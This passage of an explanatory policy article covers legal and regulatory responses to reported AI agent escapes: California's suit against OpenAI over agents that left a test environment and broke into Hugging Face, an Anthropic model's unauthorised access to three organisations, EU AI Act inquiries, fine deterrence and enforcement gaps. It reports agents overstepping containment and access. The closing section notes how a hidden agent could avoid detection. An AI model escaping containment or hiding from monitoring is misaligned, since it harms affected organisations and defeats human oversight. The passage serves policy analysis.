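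On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had been running experimental models in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, but agents got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had deployed them as a product, so the case does not fit neatly into any of the three forbidden categories. But neither Hugging Face nor, by its own account, OpenAI knew at the time what the agents were doing.

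The claims in the case have different standing:

- **What OpenAI acknowledges.** Its agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.
- **What the state says OpenAI told it.** OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.
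- **What the state alleges.** California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missing or ignoring earlier warning signs, and misleading the public about how closely it supervised the tests.
- **What a court has found.** Nothing yet.

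OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident. Other labs having the same problem may be a good argument for a general rule, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

The state relies on laws against public nuisances, which are activities that unreasonably endanger the community, and against unfair and deceptive business practices. Neither law was written for AI. Using them avoids the need to prove intent under the federal hacking law, which is hard when agents did something no person had asked for. A legal nonprofit has taken the more direct route of suing separately under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according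 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. The injunction could matter most. If a judge ordered OpenAI not to test certain models until it showed that its containment worked, the order would in effect be a conditional prohibition. Such an order would require a trial or a settlement, and it would not bind other labs.

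### The European investigations

The European Commission has gone less far, sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the Hugging Face break-in and about tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In its first requests to leading providers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

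The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies, and the Commission has made no finding against either. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

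Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Both arguments are taken from Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

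The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission. But the Act defines such testing as a planned activity to gather data outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to describe that way. The Commission has another argument. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. On that reading, a badly contained test could break the rules even without an escape. Until a court decides, it is unclear whether the Act regulates companies' tests and whether a fine would survive an appeal.

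The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These sanctions are strong against a product on sale but do little about an experimental model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

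### What a breach costs

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach.

Suppose a utility saves €400,000 a year by letting AI run a plant at night with nobody on duty. If the chance of being fined is 10 per cent and the fine is €1 million, the expected penalty is €100,000, so the breach is profitable. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise either the fine above €4 million or the chance of being fined above 40 per cent. A technical control removes the gain instead. If the plant's equipment accepts the AI's commands only while an operator is logged in and responding, the utility can't save the wages.

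Large companies face larger fines but may also gain more from a breach. A developer with annual sales of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million under the 3 per cent rule. If the chance of the maximum fine is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is €15 million. If better containment would delay a new model at a cost of €1 million a day, the developer would save money by skipping the work whenever it would take more than 15 days.

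California's penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost $200,000. If a court counted a misleading assurance to each of a million users, the total would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications about pelvic implants as separate violations.

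Ignoring voluntary guidance carries no direct penalty, even if it is detected, but the guidance can still have some effect. A bank or insurer can write the six agencies' advice into a contract, and a court in a negligence case may treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would do. Public promises can also have legal consequences. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. A company that signs and then ignores its promises could face the kind of deception claim that California has brought.

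### Models that nobody can switch off

All these sanctions work only if someone can find the responsible company and it has something to lose. OpenAI is American but does business in Australia, so the Australian government has some leverage over it. The government would have much less leverage over an anonymous developer abroad who gives an agent away and has no assets in Australia.

Downloadable models make the prohibitions harder to enforce. The OpenClaw agent runs on the user's own hardware, but many users connect it to a model on an AI company's servers, and that company can close their accounts. If the user runs a downloaded model instead, no provider can see the commands or cut the agent off. A regulator can tell the developer to stop distributing the model, but copies people already have keep working.

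Enforcement then has to focus on the outside services and systems the agent needs. If an agent pays from a bank account, a spending cap set at the bank still works. A crypto wallet has no bank to apply a cap, although an exchange can later refuse to convert the money. An agent that controls a water plant needs the plant's network, and the utility is a known organisation that inspectors can visit.

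A hidden agent on a laptop may be able to read files and record the screen without contacting a bank, a platform or an AI company that might notice it. If it never sends anything out, network monitoring won't find it either. The operating system may show an unfamiliar program or unusually heavy processor use, but someone who controls the laptop has to check.
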